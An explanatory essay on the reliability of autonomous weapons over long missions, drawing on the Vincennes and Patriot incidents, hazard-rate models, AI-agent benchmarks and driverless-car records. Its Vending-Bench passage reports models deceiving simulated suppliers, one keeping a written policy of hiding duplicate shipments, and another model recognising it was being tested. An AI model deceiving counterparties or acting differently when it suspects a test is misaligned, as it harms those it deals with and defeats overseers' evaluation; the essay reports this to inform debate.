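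When people recognise a situation, they also form expectations about it, and a failed expectation can warn them that they have misjudged it. In one of Klein's cases, a lieutenant led his crew into a house to fight what seemed to be a small kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the living room was hotter than it should have been, and the fire was strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he didn't know about. He had no rule about basements, but he had a sense of how kitchen fires behave and noticed that this one was different.

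Dennett had made the same point about robots: "To be surprised you have to have expected something else". Klein and his colleagues later developed it into a data-frame account of sensemaking. People interpret events through a frame, such as a story or a mental map, which guides them to some facts and away from others. When a fact doesn't fit, they may replace the frame, adjust it or explain the fact away. Explaining facts away keeps people from abandoning a good frame at every oddity, but it also lets them hold on to a wrong one.

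Samuel Gershman, David Blei and Yael Niv (2010) described this process mathematically, starting from a puzzle about rats. A rat learns in one box that a tone precedes a shock, then hears the tone in a second box with no shocks until its fear disappears. When the experimenters return it to the first box, the fear comes back. Gershman and his colleagues proposed that the rat inferred the second box was a different context and learned something separate there, without unlearning what it had learned in the first.

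In their model, the animal can start without a complete list of contexts. After it has assigned n observations to the contexts it knows, the chance that the next one comes from a new context is α/(n + α), where a higher α means the animal expects new contexts more readily. With α = 1 and 19 observations, that chance is 1 in 20. The animal then adjusts this chance according to how well each context predicts what it observes.

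People seem to do something similar when they move. James Heald, Máté Lengyel and Daniel Wolpert (2021) studied volunteers who held a robotic handle that pushed their hands off course. The volunteers learned to resist the push, then spent a short time learning to resist an opposite one. When the researchers made sure the movements gave no clue about which push applied, the volunteers partly returned to resisting the first. Heald and his colleagues explain this with a model in which each context has its own memory, and a person draws on each memory in proportion to how probable its context seems.

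### A worked example

A sentry watches a road where there has been gunfire in 80 percent of hours during the fighting. In a ceasefire, she would expect it in 10 percent of hours. She thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a ceasefire has begun, or odds of 1 to 19, when an hour passes without gunfire.

A silent hour has a probability of 0.9 in a ceasefire and 0.2 in fighting, so it is 4.5 times as likely in a ceasefire. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies her odds of a ceasefire by 4.5 for each silent hour, treating the hours as independent given the context. Her belief that there is a ceasefire rises to 19 percent after one silent hour, 52 percent after two and 83 percent after three.

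On a quieter front, where fighting produces gunfire in only half of all hours, silence is only 1.8 times as likely during a ceasefire as during fighting. Three silent hours would raise her belief in a ceasefire to only about 23 percent, and she would need eight to pass 80 percent. The same silence is therefore much weaker evidence of a change here than on the busier front. Angela Yu and Peter Dayan (2005) argued that the brain uses one chemical, acetylcholine, to signal the unreliability it expects and another, noradrenaline, to signal a surprise large enough to suggest that the world has changed.

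A machine could do this arithmetic faster than the sentry and without tiring. But the example assumes that silence matters and that a ceasefire is the alternative to consider. Silence could also mean that the enemy is preparing an ambush. If it does, and nobody has considered that possibility, applying Bayes' rule will make the sentry steadily more confident of the wrong answer. Gershman's model allows for a new context, but someone must still decide which observations to include. People and machines therefore both still face the frame problem at this step.

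### When to trust human judgement

In 2009 Klein, who had studied experts whose intuition worked, wrote a joint article with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career on people whose intuition failed. They agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment with reliable cues to what will happen, and long practice in it with feedback good enough to learn those cues. Firefighters can meet both conditions. People who pick stocks usually cannot, although they may feel just as sure of themselves. Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is no guide to accuracy.

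War meets the first condition better than one might expect. Kahneman and Klein listed it with poker as an activity that is very uncertain but still rewards good judgement. Getting feedback is the bigger problem. A fire commander soon sees whether the floor held, but a pilot who bombs a truck may never learn who was in it, and few soldiers experience enough ceasefires to learn what the first hours of one look like.

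They also described two kinds of environment where algorithms beat people. In the first, cues are weak and people apply their own judgement inconsistently. The second is highly predictable, and people fail only because their attention lapses. The ship's gun works in the second kind, but the month-long mission does not obviously fit either.

### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas in Iran. The flight was 27 minutes late, and the airport served both airliners and the Iranian air force.

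The crew had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. Intelligence reports had placed Iranian F-14 fighters at Bandar Abbas and warned of trouble around the 4 July holiday. A crewman then reported an identification signal associated with those fighters, which investigators thought he had probably picked up from a military aircraft still on the ground. Another crewman looked for the flight in an airline timetable and missed it. The aircraft did not answer the ship's warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency that airliners do not monitor.

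From then on, men in the control room reported that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed, as an attacker would. The ship's computers recorded that it was climbing at an airliner's speed and sending a civilian signal. One officer said it might be a commercial flight. Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles fired about seven minutes after the plane had taken off, and all 290 people on board died.

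The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed. It attributed the false reports to stress and to an unconscious attempt to make the evidence fit an expected attack, which it called "scenario fulfillment". In Klein's terms, the crew had adopted a frame and explained away the facts that contradicted it. Later analysts suggested that the display had helped to mislead the crew. The system had changed the airliner's track number and reused the old one for a distant American jet that was in fact descending, so anyone who asked about the old number would have received correct data about the jet instead of the airliner.

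The commander of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, saw much the same information, including the label "F-14", but decided that the aircraft was not a threat to his ship. He could consider the plane's height and course without also directing a gun battle.

### The Patriots, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries protected American and allied troops from Iraqi missiles. On 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado jet returning from a mission. The battery's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile heading for its radar. The jet's identification equipment was not working, and the battery's crew had less than a minute to decide. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

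On 2 April Patriots fired again, this time at an American F/A-18 that the system had identified as a ballistic missile. The pilot, Nathan White, died.

A British inquiry found that the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat in Iraq. It also found that the crew's training focused on reacting quickly and trusting the system, with too little attention to false alarms. The US Defense Science Board described Patriot's operation as largely automatic. It noted that allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units, giving the radars millions of chances to misidentify a friendly plane. Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so the base-rate problem described for civilian trucks also applies to friendly aircraft.

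John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns and concluded that the Army had automated the work without thinking enough about what the crew would still have to do. Testers had known for years that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but nobody had properly fixed the software or taught crews when to doubt it. The crew's main task was now to supervise a machine that was usually right, and people are bad at staying alert for rare errors. They could veto an attack but lacked the time and skill to judge when they should.

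Hawley later helped write *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018), which rejects the belief that automation reduces the need for training. According to the article, when machines take over a task, operators gain the new work of monitoring and coordinating with them, which requires a high level of proficiency.

Automation bias is the readiness to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a person to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or to act wrongly because it raised one. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested students in a simple flight simulator, where reliable gauges showed everything they needed to know. When a computer aid failed to mention certain events, the students using it responded correctly to 59 percent of them, compared with 97 percent for students without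 an aid. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who campaigns against autonomous weapons, told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that eliminating the bias was a "pipe dream", according to Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told*.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can cite both disasters. On the Vincennes, people misread data that the computers had recorded correctly. In Kuwait, human supervision failed to stop a machine's mistake, which suggests that a person in the loop may add less safety than people assume. But removing the crew would not have saved the Tornado, because the software would have made the same classification and there would have been nobody who might have questioned it.

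### Better than soldiers

Arkin bases his case for autonomous weapons on comparisons like these. He holds that machines need not be perfect, because soldiers aren't, and that armed robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. A robot has no fear or anger and no need to protect itself, so it can wait for better information. Arkin also lists scenario fulfilment among the human failings a robot could avoid, citing the Vincennes. He also cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians.

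Opponents sometimes answer Arkin's point badly. Taniel Yusef, a Cambridge researcher, told the same Lords committee about an algorithm that had mistaken a cat for a dog. When a peer said he had recently made the same mistake, she replied, "You didn't shoot it." But soldiers do shoot people and aircraft they have misidentified, so her reply does not answer him.

A better answer separates errors of motive from errors of recognition. A soldier who beats a prisoner usually knows that the man is a prisoner. Arkin's survey evidence concerns wrongs like this, and a machine without anger would not commit them in anger. The sceptics' argument concerns cases where nobody has realised what the situation is. Suppose that, out of every 100 wrongful attacks by soldiers, 30 come from anger or fear and 70 from honest mistakes. A machine that eliminated the first 30 would still do more harm than the soldiers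 if its rate of honest mistakes was over 43 percent higher than theirs, because 70 × 1.43 is about 100. These figures are invented, and the real ones are unknown, which weakens the case on both sides.

Klincewicz notes that in 2009 Arkin himself listed judging military necessity in the field, and telling targets apart accurately in the fog of war, among the abilities that engineers were unlikely to achieve soon. The performance of recent models on hidden obstacles suggests that the gap has narrowed, but test problems about car washes and couches do not resemble combat conditions.

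An army can also combine soldiers and machines. A machine could have warned the crew of the Vincennes that the plane was climbing and left the decision to them. A robot that does better than an unaided soldier might still do worse than a well-trained soldier with the same sensors and software. Arkin's standard is therefore a reasonable minimum, but an army that could meet a higher standard by keeping people involved would need a further reason to leave them out.

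### Errors that repeat across a fleet

Risks can also differ greatly when average error rates are equal. If 1,000 soldiers at separate posts each have a 1 percent chance of attacking wrongly on a given day, independently of the others, they make an average of 10 wrongful attacks a day. The chance of more than 20 on any day is below 1 in 500.

Now suppose 1,000 drones running the same software replace them. On 99 days in 100, conditions suit the drones and they make no mistakes. On the other day, something happens that the software misreads, such as a ceasefire, and every drone attacks wrongly. The average is still 10 wrongful attacks a day, but all 1,000 happen on the same day. An army could watch the drones for two months and still have a better than even chance of seeing none (0.99⁶⁰ is about 55 percent).

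Real cases lie between these extremes. Drones at different posts see different things, so one flaw would rarely affect them all at once. Human errors also spread through bad orders, rumours and shared training, and the Patriot crews had all learned to trust the same system. But people still vary more than copies of a program do. The commander of the Sides disagreed with the captain of the Vincennes about the same aircraft. Two copies of one program with the same inputs would have agreed, unless their designers had built in randomness.

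Engineers can correct every connected copy of shared software at once, whereas an army has to retrain people one by one. But a correction helps only if it also addresses the next failure. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre describes how Patriot crews kept their launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado so that the system could not fire by itself. When a false missile track appeared on 2 April, an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The system was still in automatic mode and fired immediately.

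## Estimating reliability over long missions

The drone in the testing example flew for six hours because a short mission was easier to test. The month-long mission in dispute is 120 times as long. Small chances of failure add up over that time, and they may also grow or shrink as the mission goes on.

### A constant chance of failure

The hazard rate is a system's chance of failing per unit of time, given that it hasn't failed yet. In the simplest model this rate, h, never changes, and the chance of getting through a time t without a failure is

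survival = e^(−h × t)

If a drone has a 99 percent chance of getting through any given day without a wrongful attack, its failure rate h is about 0.01 per day. Its chance of getting through 30 days is 0.99³⁰, or 74 percent, and through 180 days, 16 percent. To have a 99 percent chance of getting through 30 days, it would need to be about 99.97 percent reliable per day, or roughly one failure in 3,000 days.

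By the rule of three, testers need 300 month-long missions without a failure, or 9,000 days of flying, to show 99 percent reliability over a month. Testing would be easier if the hazard rate were constant, meaning that every day of a mission was equally dangerous. Then 9,000 one-day flights without a failure would show the same thing, and testers could bring the drones home each evening to clean the lenses and recharge the batteries. But if day 20 is more dangerous than day 1, one-day flights can't show how reliable the drones are over a month, because they only test the first day.

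### When the hazard rate rises or falls

The Weibull model, which engineers often use for machines that wear out, allows the hazard rate to change:

survival = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton (2026), who applied the model to AI agents, compares a rising rate to a car part wearing out and a falling one to infant mortality, where infants who survive the early danger are then fairly safe for a long time. The table shows what happens to three drones that are each 99 percent reliable on their first day.

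| k | Hazard rate | Chance of 30 days without failure | Chance of 180 days without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls | 95% | 87% |
| 1 | Constant | 74% | 16% |
| 1.2 | Rises slowly | 55% | 0.6% |

One-day tests would give all three drones the same score.

There are good reasons to expect the failure rate to rise during the month-long mission. Dust scratches the camera lens, the battery weakens, the front moves from where it was when engineers trained the software, and the enemy has more time to learn what the drone fails to respond to. There are also reasons to expect the rate to fall, since loose connectors and manufacturing faults tend to show up in the first hours, and engineers who collect failures from one mission can remove their causes before the next. Early faults matter less if the makers have already run the drone for a few days on the ground, so most of the causes that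 remain during a long mission raise the failure rate.

A fleet's average failure rate can fall even if no drone becomes more reliable, because the drones in the most dangerous places tend to fail first. Suppose an army sends 500 drones to quiet valleys, where each has a constant 0.2 percent chance of failing per day, and 500 to contested towns, where each has a constant 5 percent chance. On the first day, the fleet's average failure rate is 2.6 percent. By day 60, most of the drones in the towns have failed, and the average among the survivors is about 0.4 percent. An analyst who saw only the fleet's figures might wrongly conclude that drones become more reliable with time in the air.

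### The Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

During the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery failed because it had been running for too long. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, and the Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base never fired. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers and wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

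*Patriot Missile Defense* (General Accounting Office, 1992) explains how the system tracked Scuds. When a Patriot's radar detected something that might be a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate the area where it should appear next. If the radar found the object in that area, the system confirmed it as a Scud and kept tracking it. The system filtered out everything outside that area.

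The computer counted time in tenths of a second from when it was last switched on. To predict a position, it had to convert this count from a whole number to a decimal, and its 1970s design limited the result to 24 bits. The conversion therefore lost a little precision, and the loss grew the longer the computer ran.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the search area in metres |
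|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the shift was large enough to make the radar look in the wrong place, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The Army designed Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. Batteries were supposed to move often to avoid detection and to operate for only a few hours at each site. In Saudi Arabia, they stayed in place for long periods and faced Scuds flying at about five times the speed of sound. The tracking error is proportional to both the running time and the target's speed, so both changes made it worse.

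On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20 percent after a battery had run for eight hours. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries that long. They corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February, but never worked out how many hours a battery could run before it lost its targets. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, one day after the attack.

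Switching a battery off and on would have reset its clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The crew could have done this, but no one had told them how often it was necessary, so having people present was not enough. American commanders had decided against attaching data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. The Israelis used them, and the recorded data revealed the fault.

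The designers had assumed a limit on how long the system would run, and the users did not know about it. Any number of four-hour tests would have gone well, but a constant hazard rate estimated from them would have been badly wrong, because the danger was small for most of a day and then became very large. The failure is strong evidence for premise 1. It has less to do with premise 2, since the fault was in arithmetic and engineers fixed it soon after they saw the data. GAO reports that the Army later ran an endurance test to look for similar problems. An army could likewise fly a drone over a test range for a month before trusting it for that long. This would find faults that depend only on running time, but not those that depend on how a war changes during that month.

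### Weapons that stay fixed and weapons that learn

Engineers call the second problem drift. As Colijn and Podar describe it, a model loses accuracy when the world changes and nobody retrains it. A drone's risk of distribution shift therefore grows over time, because its training data get older every day.

Suppose, for illustration, that a drone's chance of a wrongful attack is 0.1 percent on the day after an update and rises by 0.1 percentage points each day without another. A drone updated every day would have a 97 percent chance of going a month without a wrongful attack, compared with about 63 percent for a drone out of contact all month.

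An out-of-contact drone could avoid becoming outdated if it kept learning from its own sensor data, but then it would no longer be the system that the army tested. Ayeza Areej, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad, makes this point in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. Certification covers only the version the army tested, and if the drone updates itself daily, no version has more than a day's record.

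A system that learns on its own also tends to lack correct labels. Ordinary retraining made the camera-trap classifier worse even with correct labels, and a drone on its own would have only its own judgements as labels. If it mistook a rescue service's trucks for army trucks in the first week, it would grow more confident of the mistake over the rest of the month. Areej adds that an enemy can distort what the system observes to create weaknesses in how it adapts. For example, soldiers could drive harmless decoys past the drone for days until it learned to ignore the vehicles they imitated.

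If a thousand drones each learned from a different valley, they would no longer share every flaw, which would remove one danger of a large fleet. But testing any one drone would also reveal less about the rest.

Developers could test how a weapon learns, not just one version of it, by letting many copies learn for a month in varied conditions and checking how each behaves at the end. This is a sound idea, but each trial takes a month. A less demanding compromise is to let the drone adjust to things like a dirty lens while its target list and attack rules stay fixed. This deals with changes in how things look but not with changes in what they mean, such as those a ceasefire brings.

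### How AI agents do on long tasks

Most measurements of machines working alone for long periods come from software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tests AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) on problems that skilled people have also worked on. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, where length is how long people need to do the task.

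Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard rate explained METR's early results well. At a constant hazard rate, each agent has a half-life. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggested that this is because long tasks consist of many steps, failing any one of them fails the task, and agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

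In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 3 hours. Measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. Ord's model, which assumes a constant hazard rate, puts the 80 percent horizon at 0.322 times the 50 percent horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), or about 5 hours in this case. Claude Mythos Preview therefore failed on fairly short tasks more often than Ord's model predicts.

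A falling hazard rate would produce this pattern, with more failures early and fewer later. Hamilton fitted the Weibull model to METR's data and found k to be between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading AI models and about 0.37 for people. On this reading, people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, while AI models keep failing at a higher rate. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and withdrew his earlier hypothesis.

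The conclusion may be premature, for the same reason that the mixed fleet of drones was misleading. Tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and mixing easy and hard ones can make the hazard rate appear to fall even if it falls in none of them. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper, and Zhao (2026) proved a stronger version in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If the 80 percent horizon is less than a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, as it is for Mythos Preview, a rising, constant or falling hazard rate within each task could have produced the same curve.

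Zhao addresses this by looking at agents that have tried the same task several times. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent's chance of succeeding twice at a one-hour task should equal its chance of succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the rate rises during a task, two short runs are safer than one long run, and if it falls, they are riskier.

Zhao found no model in METR's data with clear signs of a falling failure rate. In an older dataset, all five leading models showed signs of a rising rate. The signs were weaker in a newer dataset. They appeared in three of the five leading models for which Zhao could compare runs made at different times, but in none of ten models when the analysis used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. Longer tasks may instead be harder per minute, and METR's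 data cannot rule that out. So it is unclear whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they go on.

Estimates are most uncertain at the reliability levels an army would want. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would have a 99 percent horizon of only about 14 minutes. Ord calls 99 percent horizons "deeply uncertain" and notes that the Weibull curve fits the data about as well as the curve METR uses, yet gives a 99 percent horizon one-twentieth as long.

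These figures measure how long software tasks take people, not how long a machine can safely run. An agent may finish the same tasks much faster. A drone does very little work while circling over an empty road for 16 hours, but it makes 20,000 decisions if it examines that many vehicles in an hour. METR's tasks also have results that can be scored automatically, and they involve no other agents, let alone an enemy.

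### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is a closer match for a mission that consists of one simple job repeated for a long time. In it, language models ran a simulated vending machine. Each step was very simple, so that the test would mostly measure whether a model stayed coherent. Performance often deteriorated over long runs.

A harder version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 and a simulated year, with suppliers who cheat, deliveries that fail and customers who demand refunds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) then put GPT-6 Sol in second place with $14,428. Claude Opus 5.5 finished with $9,235, less than the older Opus 5, so later models do not always do better.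 Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, about four times Astra's result.

Several models now run the business at a profit for a whole simulated year, which weakens any claim that AI systems inevitably fail when they work alone for a long time. But managing more machines is still difficult for them. In *AutoVend* (2026), where one agent has to stock 20 machines from a shared warehouse, four of five language models did worse than a program that followed fixed rules.

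A model that loses money in March can earn it back by June, so its bank balance can also hide earlier mistakes. A drone cannot make up for a wrongful attack by choosing its later targets well. Five runs are too few to show that collapses are rare. Even if a model completes all five without one, the 95 percent upper bound on its chance of collapsing is 45 percent. A model can also reach a good balance through bad conduct. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived their suppliers, and that Grok made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A weapon scored only on the vehicles it destroyed could likewise score well by using methods its users would have forbidden.

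Another model spent the year suspecting that it was being tested. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, describes an Andon Labs post about Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked 12th. The model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt, and it treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed only small orders and so missed wholesale prices. The suspicion was partly right, since the test does include dishonest suppliers and bankruptcies. But a weapon that mistook a real ceasefire for part of an exercise could keep that belief for weeks if no one was there to correct it.

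### Mines and uncrewed ships

Some weapons already remain active unattended for months or years. A naval mine can lie on the sea floor until a ship's noise or magnetic field sets it off, and a land mine can still explode decades after soldiers laid it. The Pentagon's Directive does not apply to mines, but they show what it takes for a weapon to last without supervision. A land mine's pressure plate has few parts that can fail, and it does not rely on training data that could become outdated.

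A landmine's pressure plate responds to weight, so it cannot distinguish a farmer from a soldier. When a mine kills a farmer 20 years after a war, its mechanism has worked as designed, but the farmer was not a lawful target. The mechanism becomes less reliable slowly, over years, while the share of people near the mine who are enemy soldiers may fall to zero on the day the fighting ends. This is the main reason a 1996 international agreement requires certain mines to destroy or disable themselves after a set time.

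A drone that hunts vehicles has far better sensors than a mine, so it could avoid many of a mine's mistakes. But better engines and batteries would only let it attack for longer, without keeping its target criteria correct for that time. Most weapons that search for targets today operate so briefly that their instructions have little time to become outdated. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (Klare, 2019) reports that the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that hunts radars, can circle for several hours.

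Ships can stay out much longer. The US Navy and DARPA launched Sea Hunter, a 132-foot vessel with no permanent crew, in 2016. Its designers intended it to spend months at sea looking for enemy submarines, and by 2019 it had sailed from San Diego to Pearl Harbor and back without a crew. The trip is evidence that a ship can navigate without a crew for long periods, though the open ocean is much emptier than a town. But Sea Hunter's task is to report submarines to people far away, who decide what to do about them, so its voyages do not test whether it could choose targets for months.

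Klare notes that later vessels of this kind might attack submarines on their own. The vessels would meet few civilians in the deep ocean, which makes their task much easier than the drone's. But a war could end while a vessel was out of contact, and the submarine it had orders to sink would sound the same as it did during the war.

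## Using the record of driverless cars

Driverless taxis work in crowded cities, among pedestrians, roadworks and floods, whereas Sea Hunter crossed an almost empty ocean. The taxis provide the best public evidence of how machines perform in surroundings that nobody controls. Companies have run them for years with no one at the wheel, and must report even minor crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Because militaries seldom disclose how their AI fails, *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) uses the cars' crash reports to judge how AI might fail in weapons.

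### Crashes in California in 2023

Cummings sorts the crashes of driverless cars in California in 2023 into four categories.

| Cause | Share of crashes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | The car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, and the driver behind hits it |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% | A truck backs into the car's path |
| Missed detection | 10% | The car runs into a pole or a gate |
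| Planning mistake | 7% | The car sees a cyclist but takes a path that makes the cyclist ride into it |

According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only missed detections and planning mistakes. The other two categories, which make up 83 percent of the crashes, emerged once the cars were on public roads. She concludes that countries need physical test ranges for military AI, because a simulator might never reveal such failures.

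The figure of 50 percent is less certain than it looks. Cummings infers false detections from crashes in which another vehicle hit the driverless car from behind, which she says make up only about 30 percent of human crashes. But a rear-end crash doesn't prove that the car detected something that wasn't there. She also doesn't say how many crashes there were, and a category's share can rise just because other kinds of crash have become rarer.

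Later figures from Waymo, the largest American operator, suggest that this has happened. By June 2026, its cars had been in about 183 crashes that injured someone, and 88 of them (48 percent) were rear-end collisions. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 1,024 injury crashes, including 169 rear-end collisions. Since these usually involve one vehicle hitting another, human-driven cars would have been hit from behind about 85 times. Even if Waymo's cars were the ones hit in all 88 of their rear-end collisions, that is about as often as human-driven cars would have been. These figures give no sign that phantom braking causes many extra injuries, at least in Waymo's cars.

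### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street at night and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked hard but struck her, and she fell underneath it. It then moved to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She spent almost a year in hospital. Cruise later lost its California permits to operate without a driver, according to a paper from the California State Assembly.

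Pulling over is usually sensible after a crash, but here it was dangerous because the woman had ended up beneath the taxi moments earlier. The taxi had no sensors covering that area, but its camera had just detected her and its accelerometers had registered a collision. A human driver would probably have worked out where she was. Cummings adds that the software had predicted a collision at least seven seconds in advance, yet the taxi sped up as it approached.

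Cummings blames the dragging on computer vision having no memory. That is a fair description of this accident, because the taxi had evidence that the situation had changed and its software did not use it. It is too general as a claim about computer vision, since engineers can design software to store what a camera detected a moment ago. The accident also shows that a fallback manoeuvre is safe only in some conditions. Engineers who program a weapon to do something "safe" when its confidence is low have to consider when that action would be harmful.

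### Waymo's safety record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers over the same distance.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
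| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have been in about 58. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even though three is a small number. Eight such crashes would still have been 86 percent fewer than the number expected for human drivers.

The human figures come from police records in the places where Waymo operates. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most and adjusts the injury figures for unreported crashes. The comparison group contains all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, because nobody has reliable mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers alone. The result therefore shows that the cars are safer than current drivers as a group, but not how much safer they would be than a good driver. The comparison also leaves out freeways and covers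 only cities with little snow. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to compare deaths separately.

Outsiders can check much of this. Waymo publishes its data, companies must report their crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo's researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals. Swiss Re, an insurer, worked with Waymo on a study of 25 million miles and found 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90 percent fewer than for drivers of newer cars, which have better safety equipment. The Los Angeles Times did a more independent analysis of federal data for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year, but it had also put many more cars on the road.

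The record of driverless cars shows that machines can work safely in open streets, which rules out a simple version of the sceptics' argument. It does not show how much of this success is due to the software and how much to the people supporting it and the limits placed on it.

### Maps, weather limits and remote staff

Waymo's cars are Level 4 systems, which means they do all of the driving without a person ready to take over, but only in particular areas and conditions. The company maps its service areas, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has to approve the conditions in which the cars operate. Staff can withdraw cars from some roads when heavy rain makes flooding likely. Under rules that California adopted in 2026, local officials can also keep driverless cars out of certain areas during emergencies, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026).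 A car therefore doesn't have to detect a fire in a district that officials have already closed to it.

Remote staff also supply context. When the software has low confidence in its reading of a scene, it can send a question to a staff member, who looks through the car's cameras and replies. Cummings considers this help so important that she says "there is no company today that operates an actual self-driving car". She rejects as false the claims that AI drives better than people, because people assist all of the cars.

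Her claim goes too far if it means that someone else is driving. In January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica, California. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that its car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit the child. A remote worker could hardly have reacted in time. Waymo also says that an outside audit found its cars to be autonomous by industry standards.

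The safety figures measure the whole service, including its maps, weather limits and staff. Neither Cummings nor Waymo's safety data shows how often the cars signal staff for help or what they would do if nobody answered. A drone without a radio link would have to work without that help, so the most relevant number for such a weapon is missing.

### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must usually stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to let children on or off. The lights change what a driver must do, even though the bus otherwise looks the same.

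In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users intend to do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, the new predictions sometimes caused the software to treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car then drove past while the red lights were still flashing. Police had issued 12 citations by mid-November, though no car had hit anyone.

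An update to one part of the software had exposed a conflict between two sensible rules elsewhere in it. This is a reason to retest a weapon after every update, even one that seems unrelated to target selection.

Waymo finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025 and said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations had come after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

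In one of the later cases, the car stopped correctly and asked for help, but a remote worker gave it the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes how an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January and asked remote staff, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

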